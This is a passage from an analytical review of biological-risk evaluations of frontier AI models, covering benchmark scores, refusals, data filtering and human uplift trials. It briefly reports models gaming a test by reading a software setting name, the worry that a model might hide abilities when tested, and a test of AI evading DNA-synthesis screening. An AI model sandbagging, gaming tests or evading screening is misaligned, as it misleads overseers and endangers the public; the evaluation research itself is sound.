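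How far to trust the pass depends on how the model would have answered the 16 questions it refused. It needed to get 10 of them right to reach 80 percent. Random guessing would have got it about 4, for a final score of 70 percent. It probably could have managed 10, since it was right on 38 of the 44 questions it did answer, but the refused questions may also have been the hardest. A model is most likely to refuse the questions that look most dangerous, and those may cover the topics with the least published knowledge.

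The other three results are the same however one treats refusals. The model is above the line for virology and TroubleshootingBench, and below it for ProtocolQA. It therefore passed two of the four tests on raw scores, and three with OpenAI's adjustment.

Counting refusals as successes is a sensible way to avoid underestimating a model, but the resulting upper bound becomes less useful as models grow more cautious. A model that refused every question would score 100 percent. GPT-6 Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of the novice tests, and OpenAI attributes most of the very large jumps in some scores to safety training rather than to greater ability. A rise in refusal-adjusted scores over several generations therefore may not mean that models are becoming more dangerous.

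The refusals are a rough guide to what the model was trained to treat as hazardous. The two scores differ by about 27 percentage points on the tacit-knowledge test but only 4 on ProtocolQA, as one would expect from their content. The gap on TroubleshootingBench is 15 points, twice the gap on virology, and the reason for this is less obvious.

A cleaner method is to test a helpful-only model, one not trained to refuse. OpenAI does this for most of its novel-weapons tests, but its novice scores come from the ordinary model with refusals added back. SecureBio provides an outside check for virology, at least. It measured 57.8 percent for a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra after excluding refusals, and the same calculation on OpenAI's figures gives about 60 percent.

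### The test the model failed

Compared with the experts, GPT-6 Astra did worst on ProtocolQA and best on the unpublished protocols in TroubleshootingBench. This complicates the idea that the four tests measure only general scientific skill. If they did, one might expect the reverse, because ProtocolQA has the most ordinary content of the four and covers procedures that presumably appear many times in a model's training data.

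The multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA belongs to a benchmark that Ho and Berg described as largely saturated in mid-2025, meaning that models scored too close to the top for the test to distinguish between them. In OpenAI's short-answer version, a much newer model falls short of the expert line, so the format matters a great deal and may help explain the shortfall. Several faults can sometimes explain the same bad result, so a model's short answer may name a sensible one that the marker wasn't looking for. The scientists would have had the same trouble, which might be why even a strong expert scored only 54 percent.

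The shortfall is also statistically uncertain. If one treats the 108 questions as a random sample of all such questions, the 95 percent margin of error around a score of 45 percent is about 9 points. That range just reaches the 54 percent line, which is itself based on only 19 people.

Ho and Berg object, more basically, that a real attacker could look up the correct version of a published protocol. They also doubt that artificial errors resemble the ones people actually make. If they are right, a model's failure on ProtocolQA is not very reassuring. The result is still some evidence against a single general skill that raises all scores together, but it is stronger evidence that the form of a question can change how a model is judged.

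OpenAI concluded from the tests as a whole that it should, as a precaution, treat GPT-6 Astra as High. It said that further laboratory studies with people might change this classification.

### Why protein science stands in for weapon design

For the novel-weapons threshold, OpenAI looks for different skills. It thinks an expert trying to develop a new agent would be held back by, among other things, a shortage of creative ideas and the difficulty of biological design. Much of that difficulty lies in predicting what a change to a molecule or a virus will do before anyone has made it. A model that predicted well would save a weapons team a lot of trial and error in the laboratory, and would do the same for a company developing a drug or a gene therapy.

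OpenAI can therefore test the skill on harmless material. In each of its four tests, the model is given some experimental data and predicts results it was not given. Three use unpublished experiments, so the model cannot have memorised the answers.

| Test | What the model predicts | Measure | Indicative threshold | GPT-6 Astra | Helpful-only version | GPT-5.6 Sol (the previous model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
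| Viral capsid packaging | How well altered virus shells package their contents | Rank correlation | 0.600 | 0.528 | – | 0.529 |
| SHP2 protein function | How small changes affect a human protein | R² | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Coronavirus cell entry | Which virus proteins can use which animal receptors | Composite score | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Phage–plasmid evolution | Which mutations will appear next | Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | 9.40 | 13.13 | 12.58 | – |

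Dyno Therapeutics' capsid test concerns the shell, or capsid, of a virus that gene therapists use to deliver DNA. The model is given 5,000 variants of the shell with known results and then scores 1,100 new ones. The test is graded by the rank correlation between the model's ordering and the true one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. A simple method based on ESM-2, a freely available model trained on protein sequences, scores 0.288. GPT-6 Astra scores much higher than that, but no higher than its predecessor.

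The biotechnology company Velocity Bio tested 411 variants of SHP2, a well-studied human protein, each with a single change. OpenAI gives the model about half of the results, and the model predicts the rest. R² is roughly the share of the variation in those remaining results that the predictions account for. Some variants were surprisingly active, and predicting those takes more than spotting an obvious pattern. Three tests have scores for both models, and GPT-6 Astra clearly improved only on this one.

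The coronavirus test is the closest to a real pathogen. Academic researchers had already measured how well proteins from three little-known bat viruses could get into cells using receptors from 35 mammals. They used particles that could not reproduce and introduced no new mutations. The model has to rank results that OpenAI has held back.

In the phage–plasmid test, viruses that infect bacteria evolve for 30 days alongside small loops of bacterial DNA. Each day the model receives the data so far and assigns a probability to every mutation that might come next. The score is lower when the model gave higher probabilities to the mutations that occurred. If the score is an average per mutation in natural logarithms, as is usual, going from the helpful-only version's 12.58 to the line at 9.40 would mean giving those mutations about 24 times as much probability (e^3.18 ≈ 24). OpenAI based this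 line partly on a simple forecast, which assumes that the places that mutated often in other runs will do so again.

### What OpenAI concedes about the proxies

OpenAI acknowledges the gap between these tasks and making a weapon. It says that predicting changes to SHP2 is not itself a biological threat, that its coronavirus test is less directly relevant than the design problem it stands in for, and that the phages infect bacteria, not people. It considers the SHP2 test more constrained than designing something new, so it takes a low score as a sign that the model's more dangerous abilities are also limited.

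That reasoning works only if a designer would need the skill the easier task requires, so it is less convincing if a specialised tool could provide that skill instead. Ho and Berg point out that biological design tools such as AlphaFold 3 may matter more than language models for the worst harms. OpenAI partly deals with this by giving the model such tools. In the phage test, for example, the model can use several families of models trained on proteins and DNA.

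The thresholds for the novel-weapons tests are less firm than those for the novice tests. OpenAI chose 0.60 for SHP2 and 0.75 for the coronavirus test after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, but it did not give the tests to people and report their scores. It says that setting an indicative threshold is difficult for three of the four tests, and it expects to revise its methods and thresholds. A score of 0.61 on SHP2 would therefore show that the model had passed a level that informed people considered worrying, but it's much less clear what a weapons team could then do.

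Two older tests show how a proxy can mislead even when the science behind it looks sound. In one, the protein-binding test, the model had to identify which of five candidates would bind to a target, without being told that only one would. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.0 percent, against 7.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and an indicative threshold of 30 percent. Picking one candidate at random would be right about a fifth of the time, so the zero probably reflects how the model handled the unknown number of binders rather than total ignorance of biochemistry. OpenAI also found that some interim versions had worked out the number from the name of a setting in the test software, which takes no knowledge of biology.

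In the DNA-design test, the model and Ledidi, a free design program, each generated sequences that certain proteins were meant to bind strongly. The model's sequences won 11.27 percent of the time, far below the 90 percent threshold. Other AI models judged the sequences by predicting binding, and nobody made the DNA to check the predictions. OpenAI feared that as models improved, it would get harder to tell a real advance from skill at copying the judging models' mistakes. It has retired both tests in favour of ones that rely more on laboratory results.

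A model can also meet OpenAI's Critical threshold by completing the whole engineering cycle without human help, which none of the four tests measures. OpenAI has since begun to explore this ability with a simulated laboratory project, and Turner (2026) quotes its description in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. GPT-6.2 Astra, the next flagship model, had to modify three harmless organisms, operate instruments and recover from mistakes over what would be weeks of work. OpenAI does not yet have an indicative threshold for this test. It also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to see whether the model would come up with new threats from open-ended prompts. They found it weak at this and reported that it struggled to combine known concepts creatively.

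### What other companies and outside testers add

Anthropic has moved most of its attention to the novel-weapons threshold. As MCNAIR explains in an outside review of the company's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to help novices with known weapons. Its tests now measure whether a model could replace rare specialists or meaningfully speed up their work. Some tests involve people and others are automated. The newest automated test MCNAIR knew of was an RNA sequence design task, which Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026. It sounds similar to OpenAI's design tests in that RNA design is also an ordinary research skill.

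Google DeepMind has relied more on exam-style questions than OpenAI or Anthropic. Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that automatically graded question sets made up about 80 percent of its biological risk tests, compared with 50 percent of OpenAI's and 40 percent of Anthropic's. Google DeepMind also used its reference scenarios when it assessed Gemini 3 Pro later that year.

Using fewer question sets does not necessarily make a company's evidence clearer, since readers can at least look at sample questions from a public benchmark, whereas developers often say little about their other tests. Ho and Berg give the example of a planning trial for Claude Opus 4, in which people using only the internet scored 25 percent and Anthropic set the level for significant additional risk at a fivefold improvement. Taken literally, that level is 125 percent. There may be a good explanation, such as a scoring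 scale that goes above 100, but Anthropic did not publish the scale. Even so, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) counts Anthropic's report on Claude 4 among the most detailed of its time, along with those on OpenAI's o3 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Ho and Berg also complained that outsiders rarely learn how one company's model does on another company's tests. SecureBio helps by giving models from different developers the same questions. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) lists GPT-6.2 Astra's VCT score as about 61 percent, at the top of the chart alongside Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The model does equally well on a revised version that SecureBio designed to be harder to pass by shortcuts, so its virology score probably reflects more than exam technique.

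The other results are mixed. Compared with earlier models, GPT-6.2 Astra improved modestly on questions about human pathogens but did worse on molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge. SecureBio saw no step change in biological ability. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) similarly reads OpenAI's own figures as showing a slight fall on the novice tests and a small net gain on the novel-weapons tests.

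Another SecureBio test is much more plausibly specific to weapons. It measures whether a model, acting on its own, can get orders past DNA manufacturers' safety screening, a skill with little use in ordinary research. The helpful-only version of GPT-6 Astra scored 72.8 percent, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 72.6 percent, and GPT-6.2 Astra then scored 69.8 percent. One of GPT-6 Astra's responses was the first to earn full marks, although SecureBio's reviewers were unsure that it would work in practice. By contrast, between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, scores for rebuilding published biological AI tools, which is ordinary computational science, rose from 69 to 83 percent of the original tools' performance.

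### Whether cheap tests can still rule anything out

Ho and Berg's main criticism is that benchmarks leave out most of what makes real laboratory work difficult. Some tacit knowledge is manual skill, which no written exam can measure. The tests also don't cover access to a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. Ho and Berg don't regard either objection as decisive, because virologists do not seem to rank manual skill far above the other obstacles and many people already have access to a laboratory.

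SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* accepts much of this criticism but still defends the tests. It ranks evidence from weakest to strongest: theoretical arguments, tests of the model alone, laboratory trials with people, and actual attacks or near misses. A large trial costs millions of dollars and may be out of date within months, while a benchmark costs tens or hundreds of thousands to develop and much less to run again on each new model. SecureBio compares benchmarks to test-tube studies in drug development, which do not prove that a medicine works but are still worth doing before a clinical trial.

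The most important argument in defence of cheap tests is that they can rule capabilities out. If a model clearly lacks some knowledge that an attacker would need, evaluators can be more confident that it doesn't pose the corresponding risk. SecureBio writes such tests and so has an interest in defending them, but Ho and Berg agree on this point.

Both sides also agree that a low score could mislead. A determined user may get more out of a model than the testers did, for instance with better tools or further training. A model might recognise that it is being tested and hide what it can do, which is Mowshowitz's worry about the latest OpenAI results. Developers also have an incentive to report low scores, because a model that looks safe needs fewer restrictions. SecureBio adds that wrongly clearing a dangerous model would be far worse than wrongly restricting a safe one, so developers should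 require stronger evidence to rule out danger than is usual for scientific findings.

What happens to the argument once models pass most of the tests can be worked out with some made-up numbers. Say a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its new model could really help a novice make a weapon, and that a model with this ability would pass a certain test 95 percent of the time. Let q be the chance that a model without the ability passes anyway. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a model which passes is dangerous is:

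P(dangerous | pass) = (0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × q)

When the test is new and few harmless models can pass it, q might be 0.1. A pass then raises the developer's estimate from 10 to about 51 percent, and a failure lowers it to about 0.6 percent. Some years later, nearly every capable model passes, including harmless ones, and q is 0.9. A pass now leaves the estimate at 10.5 percent, so the developer has learned almost nothing. A failure could still provide some reassurance, but new models hardly ever fail.

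OpenAI suspects that one of its novice tests, the tacit-knowledge test, is saturated and that another, TroubleshootingBench, is close to it. It is considering retiring both. GPT-6 Astra's raw score on TroubleshootingBench is only 48 percent, so "close to saturated" is an odd description unless the practical maximum is well below 100 percent, perhaps because some of the questions have more than one defensible answer.

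ProtocolQA could in principle still show that the model is below the novice threshold, because the model failed it. If a novice could not succeed without the skill ProtocolQA measures, one clear failure would be enough, whatever the other three scores were. OpenAI evidently doesn't treat the failure as decisive, which seems right given the doubts about the test's format, its small sample and the relevance of published protocols. But then no test in the set serves the purpose SecureBio describes, so the defence is now weak for the novice threshold.

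When models saturate a benchmark, developers usually write harder questions, but a low score on those may not be reassuring. The amount of help a novice needs to make a known weapon does not grow just because models improve. If a developer replaces a test that its models pass with one that they fail, the new result is reassuring only if the old test was too easy to capture what a novice needs. New questions would have to be more like the real work, not just harder.

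The rule-out argument is stronger for novel weapons, because GPT-6 Astra scores below all four lines, and well below them on the SHP2, coronavirus and phage tests. It comes closest on capsid packaging, where it scores 0.528 against a line of 0.600. OpenAI relies on these results when it concludes that the model need not be treated as Critical. But OpenAI chose the lines largely by expert judgment, and the tasks cover only a small part of what a weapons team would have to do. A model that fails at prediction could also still help such a team in other ways.

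SecureBio has proposed a way to make cheap tests informative again after models begin to pass them. Researchers running a large trial with people could record what the participants asked the model and where its advice failed them, then look for benchmark questions on which models make the same mistakes. SecureBio calls these questions "correlates of uplift", after the blood measurements that vaccine researchers use to predict protection. A developer could then run them on each new model and estimate, without another trial, whether novices would now do better. But the method needs a trial in which the model's help made a measurable difference, or at least one detailed enough to show why it did not.

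## Whether hazard scores rise with general ability

If biological risk tests mainly measure general competence, models should rank in nearly the same order on them as on tests of mathematics, reading and common sense. Researchers can check this by comparing scores across many models. They can also train a model without the hazardous material and see whether it is still good at everything else.

### A hazard test that behaves like an ordinary benchmark

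Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, worried that developers could pass off ordinary progress as progress on safety. They therefore measured how closely various safety benchmarks follow general ability. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 general benchmarks, including mathematics problems, medical exam questions and common-sense puzzles, and put all the scores on a common scale. Principal component analysis then gave them a single general score for each model, a weighted sum of its 12 results:

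gᵢ = w₁zᵢ₁ + w₂zᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂zᵢ₁₂

Here zᵢ₁ is model i's rescaled score on the first benchmark, and so on. The method picks the weights that spread the models' g scores as widely as possible. g accounted for 71 percent of the variation in the 12 sets of scores. Ren and colleagues then used a rank correlation to compare the models' order on g with their order on each safety benchmark.

Scores on WMDP's biology questions, which test hazardous knowledge, had a correlation of 0.875 with general ability. The paper reports this as −87.5 percent because it reverses the scores so that higher means safer. For WMDP's chemistry questions, the correlation was 0.81. The biology scores correlated even more strongly with the computing power used in training, at 0.91, among the 21 models for which an estimate of that computing power was available.

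These correlations are high, but about what one would expect of an ordinary benchmark. Epoch AI has since compared newer general benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of them, and 0.90 between each benchmark and an overall index of ability. The 0.90 figure is the fairer comparison for WMDP, although it is somewhat inflated because the index is built from the same benchmarks. Another safety measure, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), had a weak negative correlation with general ability in Ren and colleagues' data, between −0.28 and −0.43.

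### Why the link may be looser among today's leading models

Ren and colleagues' models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to the far larger Mixtral 8x22B. Almost any test would rank those two the same way, so including such different models can raise the correlations between tests. Epoch AI warns that the wide range of release dates in its own data has a similar effect.

A standard formula gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. If the correlation is r in a wide group of models, and a narrower group has only a fraction u of the spread in ability, the correlation in the narrower group is about:

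r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r = 0.875 and u = 0.3, r′ is about 0.48. The formula assumes a straight-line relationship with even scatter, which real scores only approximate. Still, the correlation could be strong across several years of models but only moderate among the few current models a regulator is comparing.

Newer studies give different estimates of how much of the variation a single general factor explains. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) puts it at 79 percent among frontier models, while Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds about half. *Messier* (2026), which covers models working as agents, gets 55 percent when it combines benchmarks into five broad groups but only 25 to 34 percent when it treats them separately. Small samples are also a problem. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of agent-safety benchmarks, the correlation between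 one safety measure and general knowledge fell from 0.85 with nine models to 0.16 with twenty.

Newer evidence on biology mostly agrees with Ren and colleagues' result, but is less precise. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, tested twelve commercial models released over 41 months and found that hazardous chemical and biological knowledge rose within all four model families. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.82 across 32 models between how often a model's biological output was hazardous and how often it was valid. The correlation was just as high after adjusting for refusals. Some of it probably results from how the measures were constructed, because both come from the same series of checks and invalid output can hardly be hazardous.

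SecureBio's April 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 included two tests modelled on the VCT, SecureBio's virology troubleshooting test. One covers methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs, and the other covers work on pathogens of particular concern. GPT-5.5 scored 56 percent on the first and 65 percent on the second, and did better than the human experts on both. It also beat them on the VCT itself and on a test of very rare expert knowledge. Its lead over the experts was about as large on general laboratory methods as on pathogen work, so the pathogen result does not suggest a special aptitude for dangerous work.

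Hazard scores and general ability do not always rise together. GPT-6 Astra was clearly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding biological AI tools, but hardly any better at getting orders past DNA screening. This is only one comparison between two models.

Repeating Ren and colleagues' calculation with WMDP today would tell us little, because strong models now have similarly high scores. According to *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025), Nova Premier scored 84 percent on the biology questions, only 2 points more than the weaker Nova Pro, though the gap was wider on two tests of laboratory procedure. When scores are this close, chance affects the ranking more and the correlation falls, even if hazardous knowledge still depends on general ability. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) also find that many tasks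 no longer distinguish between models. They find that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks thought to matter for real-world risk, so general progress is improving more than performance on quiz questions.

SecureBio publishes a Bio Capabilities Index calculated by the same method as Epoch AI's general index. Comparing models' scores on the two indexes may now give a better test of whether hazard scores rise with general ability. Limiting the comparison to models released within the same year would remove much of the effect of release date.

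Even a perfect correlation would not show why hazard scores rise with general ability. Larger models train on more text, reason better, and remember more facts, including hazardous ones. Their hazard scores could therefore rise because better reasoning lets them work out the answers, or because they have retained more virology. If the cause is retained facts, a developer could leave those facts out of the training data, but it could not take away reasoning without making the model worse at science.

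### Training without the hazardous text

Researchers can separate these explanations by training models that differ only in their training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For the filtered models, they first removed documents related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8 percent of the main training collection. Less strict filters passed the flagged documents to a small classifier and kept those it classified as harmless.

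The researchers also had to fix the test, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on WMDP's biology questions. They removed the questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone. In a second version, they hid the list of options, scored each answer separately, and checked which one the model assigned the highest probability.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues ran a similar experiment at Anthropic, reported in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). They used a classifier to remove text about CBRN weapons from the pretraining data of a model they describe only as medium-sized. The table compares the results. Guessing would score 25 percent on all three tests, so the last column counts only the part of the score above 25 percent.

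| Study and test | Unfiltered model | Filtered models | Share of above-chance score removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, options shown | 43.0% | 34.0–36.8% | 35–50% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4–26.8% | 84–100% |
| Chen and colleagues | 33.7% | 30.8% | 33% |

Filtering hardly changed general ability. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model averaged 56.1 percent on four general benchmarks, and the filtered ones averaged between 55.5 and 57.9. Chen and colleagues found no significant drop on any of their harmless tests at the filter setting they chose. This is good evidence that a model can lack much of the knowledge WMDP tests and still match an otherwise identical model on other tasks. The high correlation in Ren and colleagues' data was therefore not inevitable, and arose at least partly because developers didn't filter that knowledge out of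 the training data.

Some developers have stopped training models on hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it filtered such knowledge from the training data of its open-weight model, which anyone can download.

Hazardous science is still hard to separate from ordinary science. When Chen and colleagues filtered training data more aggressively, performance fell mainly in ordinary chemistry and biology. They also added a second classifier, the one that had best recognised harmful documents in a trial, and the hazard score rose slightly instead of falling. They suspect that real training documents differ too much from the artificial ones in the trial.

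Suppressing hazardous knowledge after training is much weaker evidence that it can be separated from general ability. O'Brien and colleagues also tried circuit-breaking, which scrambles a trained model's internal processing of hazardous topics. It lowered multiple-choice scores even more than filtering did. But when they trained the models further on ordinary encyclopedia text with no special biological content, the suppressed knowledge quickly returned, so the models had evidently kept it. The filtered models still lacked it after the same training. A low hazard score could therefore mean either that a model lacks the knowledge or that it has the knowledge but doesn't show it.

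### Filtered models still improve as they grow

All these language models are weak by current standards. Chen and colleagues' unfiltered model scored less than 9 points above guessing, and O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once theirs passed 50 percent on the standard WMDP biology test. A stronger model might work out missing facts from the ones it has.

Studies that varied the size of their models give some reassurance that hazardous knowledge need not rise with general ability. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), researchers tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping biology. The filter became more effective as the models grew. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a method, developed with the company AE Studio, in which only a removable part of the model learns from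 virology text during training. Deleting that part worked about as well as filtering at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and the gap between the models with and without it widened with size. The researchers measured how well the models predicted text, not how well they did real tasks.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found the same trend in models trained on protein sequences instead of text. They trained some models with viral proteins and some without, then tested how well each ranked mutations by their laboratory-measured effects. At 3 billion parameters, removing the viral proteins lowered the average rank correlation for viral mutations by 0.124 and left the non-viral results almost unchanged. Most of the loss came from one family of viruses, and the filter made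 hardly any difference for some others.

A filtered model can keep improving even as the gap between it and an unfiltered model widens. As Maiwald and colleagues' models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered models' correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196, and the filtered models' rose by 0.071, or 36 percent as much (with a margin of error from 13 to 60 percent). The filtered models had seen no viral proteins, though some closely related non-viral ones remained in their training data. They still got better at predicting viral mutations as they got better at proteins in general. If language models behave similarly, filtering would delay a growing model from reaching a given level of hazardous ability, but might not prevent it.

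Maiwald and colleagues also restored the lost performance by training the filtered models on the removed sequences. For the largest model, this cost about $80 in computing time. By the usual rule of thumb for estimating training compute, that is less than half a percent of the computing used to train the model originally. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) similarly finds that harmful capabilities may be recoverable after filtering. The general model probably already has most of what it needs, so it can learn the specialised part quickly.

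### When the missing facts are supplied

A model that never learned a fact may be able to look it up. O'Brien and colleagues tested part of this by asking models 1,000 questions based on biology papers, with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. The researchers conclude that filtering cannot stop a model from using hazardous information it is given, for example by a search tool.

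The test was easier than real research because the models did not have to find the right paper, and the researchers designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that if a search tool can find the information, a person could use the tool without the model, so the model may add little. That argument is convincing for simple facts, but less so for a novice who has found the right paper and can't tell why its procedure isn't working. Anthropic and OpenAI expect an assistant to matter most in that situation.

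The language-model experiments by O'Brien, Chen and their colleagues did not measure that kind of help, because their hazard tests were multiple-choice questions about facts. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works on scientific knowledge because such knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents. By the same reasoning, filtering should work badly on troubleshooting, because a model can learn to diagnose a failed experiment from almost any part of experimental biology. Anthropic likewise acknowledges that some dual-use abilities may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

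### Whether a threshold could respond only to weapons-relevant ability

A developer could build a test around facts that matter for weapons and have little use elsewhere. The filtering results suggest that a model could be excellent at biology and still score low on such a test. But the score would only matter if attackers lacked those facts and could not look them up. If novices mostly need help working out what went wrong, a model with a low score could still help them a great deal.

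Alternatively, a developer could subtract the part of the hazard score that general ability predicts. If h is a model's hazard score and g its general score, the remainder is:

e = h − (a + bg)

where a and b come from fitting a line through many models' results. A large positive remainder would suggest an unusual aptitude for hazardous work. Suppose the line predicts 60 percent on a virology test and the model scores 61. The remainder is only 1 point, so nothing about the model is unusual, but a novice using it gets the help of a model that scores 61. The novice thresholds concern how much the model helps, so the remainder could help explain why a model crossed but could not show that it hadn't.

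The most useful experiment not yet done would give filtered and unfiltered versions of the same model the same search tools and troubleshooting problems. If the filtered version did clearly worse on problems with dangerous pathogens but not on those with ordinary cell cultures, some of the relevant skill would be specific to hazardous work, and a narrow threshold could be based on that skill. If both versions did equally well, general competence would be enough for the task. The models would have to be far larger than those in the filtering studies, because a weak model would fail both sets of problems. Training two such models would be very expensive, but a removable virology module like the one AE Studio developed could provide both versions from a single training run.

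## What trials with people have found

The thresholds describe what a person could do with a model's help, which no test of the model alone can measure. An uplift trial comes closer to measuring this. Researchers give a group of people the same task and randomly assign some of them to use a model as well as the internet, and the rest to use only the internet. They then compare the results. Random assignment keeps the more able or motivated participants from collecting in one group. Ideally, the graders don't know who had the model.

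An uplift trial still needs a proxy task. Researchers can have participants plan an attack on paper, which is specific to weapons but doesn't show whether the plan would work. Or they can have participants do harmless laboratory work and observe whether it succeeds, but a good result shows only that the model is a useful laboratory assistant.

### Early trials found no clear effect

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviews the first few studies. In the earliest, small groups of students with no scientific training used chatbots to explore how someone might plan a biological attack. The researchers concluded that language models would make pandemic agents widely accessible. But the study had no comparison group, so the students might have done just as well with a search engine.

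The research organisation RAND had 45 people, in 15 teams, plan biological attacks using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. The plans made with a model were not significantly more viable. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) gives the p-value as 0.64, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 64 percent of the time. It also notes that RAND tested models from summer 2023.

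OpenAI published a larger trial, using GPT-4, in 2024. Half of its 100 participants had PhDs in biology and half were undergraduates. Participants with access to GPT-4 were slightly more accurate on tasks about creating a biological threat than those without it, but again the difference was not statistically significant. Both trials used only written tasks about biological weapons. Neither shows that the models made no difference, and the earlier trial, with 15 teams, could have detected only a large effect.

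### Anthropic's planning trial with Claude Opus 4

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The internet-only group scored 25 percent on average, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42 percent, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63 percent. Anthropic reports these results as uplifts of 1.70 and 2.53 times. Claude Sonnet 3.7, tested in the previous round, had an uplift of 1.53 times under Deloitte's updated rubric.

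Anthropic had classed an uplift of 2.8 times or less as acceptable, and one of 5 times or more as a significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged it too close to the 2.8 limit to rule out that the model had crossed the novice threshold. This was one reason for the precautionary designation that Anthropic announced in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

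The trial was too small to show clearly whether the model was above or below the lower line. Anthropic lists plus or minus 13 points for both the internet-only and Opus 4 scores. If that is the standard deviation among about nine people in each group, the 95 percent range for Opus 4's uplift is roughly 1.8 to 3.6 times, which includes the lower line but not the upper one. The uplift also depends heavily on the comparison group's score. If the internet-only participants had averaged 22 percent instead of 25, the same Opus 4 score would have given an uplift of 2.9 times.

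As Ho and Berg's example showed, a score of 25 percent cannot improve fivefold when the maximum is 100 percent. But Anthropic gives an alternative for the upper threshold, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If that means a score of 80 percent, a better model could reach it.

The rubric gives credit for parts of a plan, so a score of 63 percent doesn't mean a 63 percent chance of success. Every participant, with or without Claude, made critical errors. If one such error is enough to stop an attack, none of the plans would have worked, and the uplift in actual success was zero. Claude still seems to have brought people closer to success, since Anthropic reports substantially fewer critical failures among those who used the Claude 4 models. Anthropic calls written trials much weaker tests than real scenarios, which also involve practical know-how, persistence and getting materials.

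The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed a human trial for only one of seven AI developers, Anthropic.

Anthropic has since run a virology trial with later models. According to *Section 2*, a set of outside notes on the company's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, participants using that model still averaged 4.3 critical failures, though this was fewer than the 6.6 for those using Claude Opus 4.6. Scores ranged from 0.27 for the comparison group to 0.68 for Mythos Preview working as an agent.

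The same notes report that, on a biological sequence task from Dyno Therapeutics, Mythos Preview scored above the 75th percentile of a group of leading US specialists in machine learning and biology. The novel-weapons threshold mostly concerns how much better experts would do with the model's help, which this comparison did not measure.

### Two larger trials that disagree

Gupta and colleagues, who worked at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, ran a much larger planning trial with 527 participants across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, including about 140 in biology. The biology participants had taken at least one relevant college course but had not completed a degree in the subject. Each received a fictional attacker's profile and a fixed scenario with a small budget, and wrote an attack plan. Some had an unreleased AI model from the start, some never had it, and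 some planned without it and then revised their plans with it. Experts graded every stage without knowing which plans had involved the model.

The researchers counted uplift as "material" only if, on at least one measure, the model produced a statistically significant gain of at least a tenth of the scale, both for people planning from scratch and for people revising a plan. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Biology showed the least uplift of the four areas, even though experts rated the model's instruction as at least as good as an expert's in 19 percent of the biology plans they assessed.

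The trials used different models, scenarios and scoring systems, which may explain why Amazon's result seems to contradict Anthropic's. Under Amazon's standard, a real but one-sided improvement could count as no material uplift. The Amazon trial does at least show that a model can explain things as well as an expert without making novices' plans materially better.

The most positive result comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio and elsewhere. They gave 57 novices biology problems that could be solved at a computer and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Some participants could use several leading models from mid-2025, including Claude Opus 4 once it became available.

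Novices' accuracy rose from about 5 percent without models to just over 17 percent with them, a little more than threefold. The headline figure of 4.16 times (95 percent range 2.63 to 6.87) is larger because it is a ratio of odds rather than of success rates. On SecureBio's virology troubleshooting test, novices scored 27.7 percent with models and 5.1 percent without, while experts using only the internet scored 22.2 percent.

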